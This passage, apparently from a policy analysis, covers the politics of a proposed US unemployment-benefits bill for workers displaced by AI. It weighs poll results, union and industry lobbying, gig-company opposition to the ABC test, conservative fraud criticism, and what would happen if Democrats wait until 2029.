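Blake reported that nearly 80% of Americans in an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organization, said protecting workers in the age of AI was extremely or very important. Few bills can expect nearly that much agreement. But the question was about importance and did not mention a policy or a price, so a Republican who wants more apprenticeships and a Democrat who wants a token tax could both answer "extremely."

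Earlier polls asked what people expect or fear:

| Poll | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, August 2024 | Will AI lead to more or fewer U.S. jobs over the next 20 years? | 64% fewer, 5% more |
| Reuters/Ipsos, August 2025 | Are you concerned that AI will put too many people out of work permanently? | 71% concerned |

The questions are paraphrased. Pew also asked AI experts, and only 39% expected fewer jobs. These results help explain why so many members have introduced bills, and why GovAI describes AI's effect on workers as a concern in both parties.

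These polls are weak evidence of whether voters would back Wyden's bill. Pollsters could learn more by asking whether people support raising unemployment benefits to 75% of pay if employers had to pay about $100 more a year for each worker. Support would almost certainly be lower than 80%, and it would probably divide by party. Voters can also care about a problem without basing their vote on it. The party that won the midterms says the election was about the cost of living.

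### Lobbying

Unions and their allies want Congress to act but have not united behind one bill. Senator Mark Kelly's bill has the widest public support, including from the presidents of the Teamsters and the American Federation of Teachers, according to his office. The Teamsters' endorsement could help because the union's president, Sean O'Brien, has good relations with some Republicans and spoke at their 2024 convention. But O'Brien praised the bill for protecting workers "as their job evolves" and did not mention its taxes.

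Forty organizations led by the Economic Policy Institute (2026), the AFL-CIO's technology institute and two other groups also wrote to Congress this year about discrimination, privacy and workers' rights as well as economic security. Their demands compete with unemployment insurance for a place in whatever AI bill Schumer brings up in late 2027.

AI companies have mostly supported measures that cost them nothing. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, endorsed the publicly funded Workforce of the Future Act. The industry has also spent heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a political committee whose backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates who oppose strict AI rules. The committee has had little reason to fight over unemployment benefits so far, but it would have reason to fight a tax on tokens or data centers.

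The strongest opposition to a benefits bill may come from companies unconnected to AI layoffs. Under the ABC test in Wyden's 2025 bill, ride-hailing and delivery companies would probably owe unemployment taxes on their drivers. After California adopted a similar test, Uber, Lyft and other companies spent more than $200 million on a successful 2020 ballot measure to exempt themselves. Dropping the test would remove a powerful opponent, but gig workers would lose their best chance of full benefits and be left with the jobseeker allowance.

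Conservative groups have focused their criticism on the allowance. In May, the New York Post op-ed *Dem Policymakers Plan to Exploit AI Job Fears* (2026), by an American Enterprise Institute writer, compared plans for new AI benefits to the pandemic program for the self-employed and called them a recipe for fraud. It also argued that the government already spends $1.2 trillion a year on more than 90 programs for people with low incomes. Most of that money goes to health care and other aid that a laid-off claims supervisor with savings could not get, so the total is a poor measure of the help available to someone like Dana. The warning about fraud is harder to answer, and Republicans will probably repeat it at every hearing Wyden holds.

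### If Democrats wait for 2029

Hearings and a cost estimate from the Congressional Budget Office would be useful even if Trump vetoed the bill. Wyden could settle the open questions about transition wages, check which sections the reconciliation rules allow, and have a finished text ready. To enact it, Democrats would still have to win the presidency in 2028 and keep both chambers.

Wyden's draft gave states about 14 months to change their laws. If a new president signed a similar bill in April 2029, the higher benefits would start around June 2030, just after the period Amodei's forecast covers. Until then, limits like Florida's would stay in place unless the state or an emergency law changed them.
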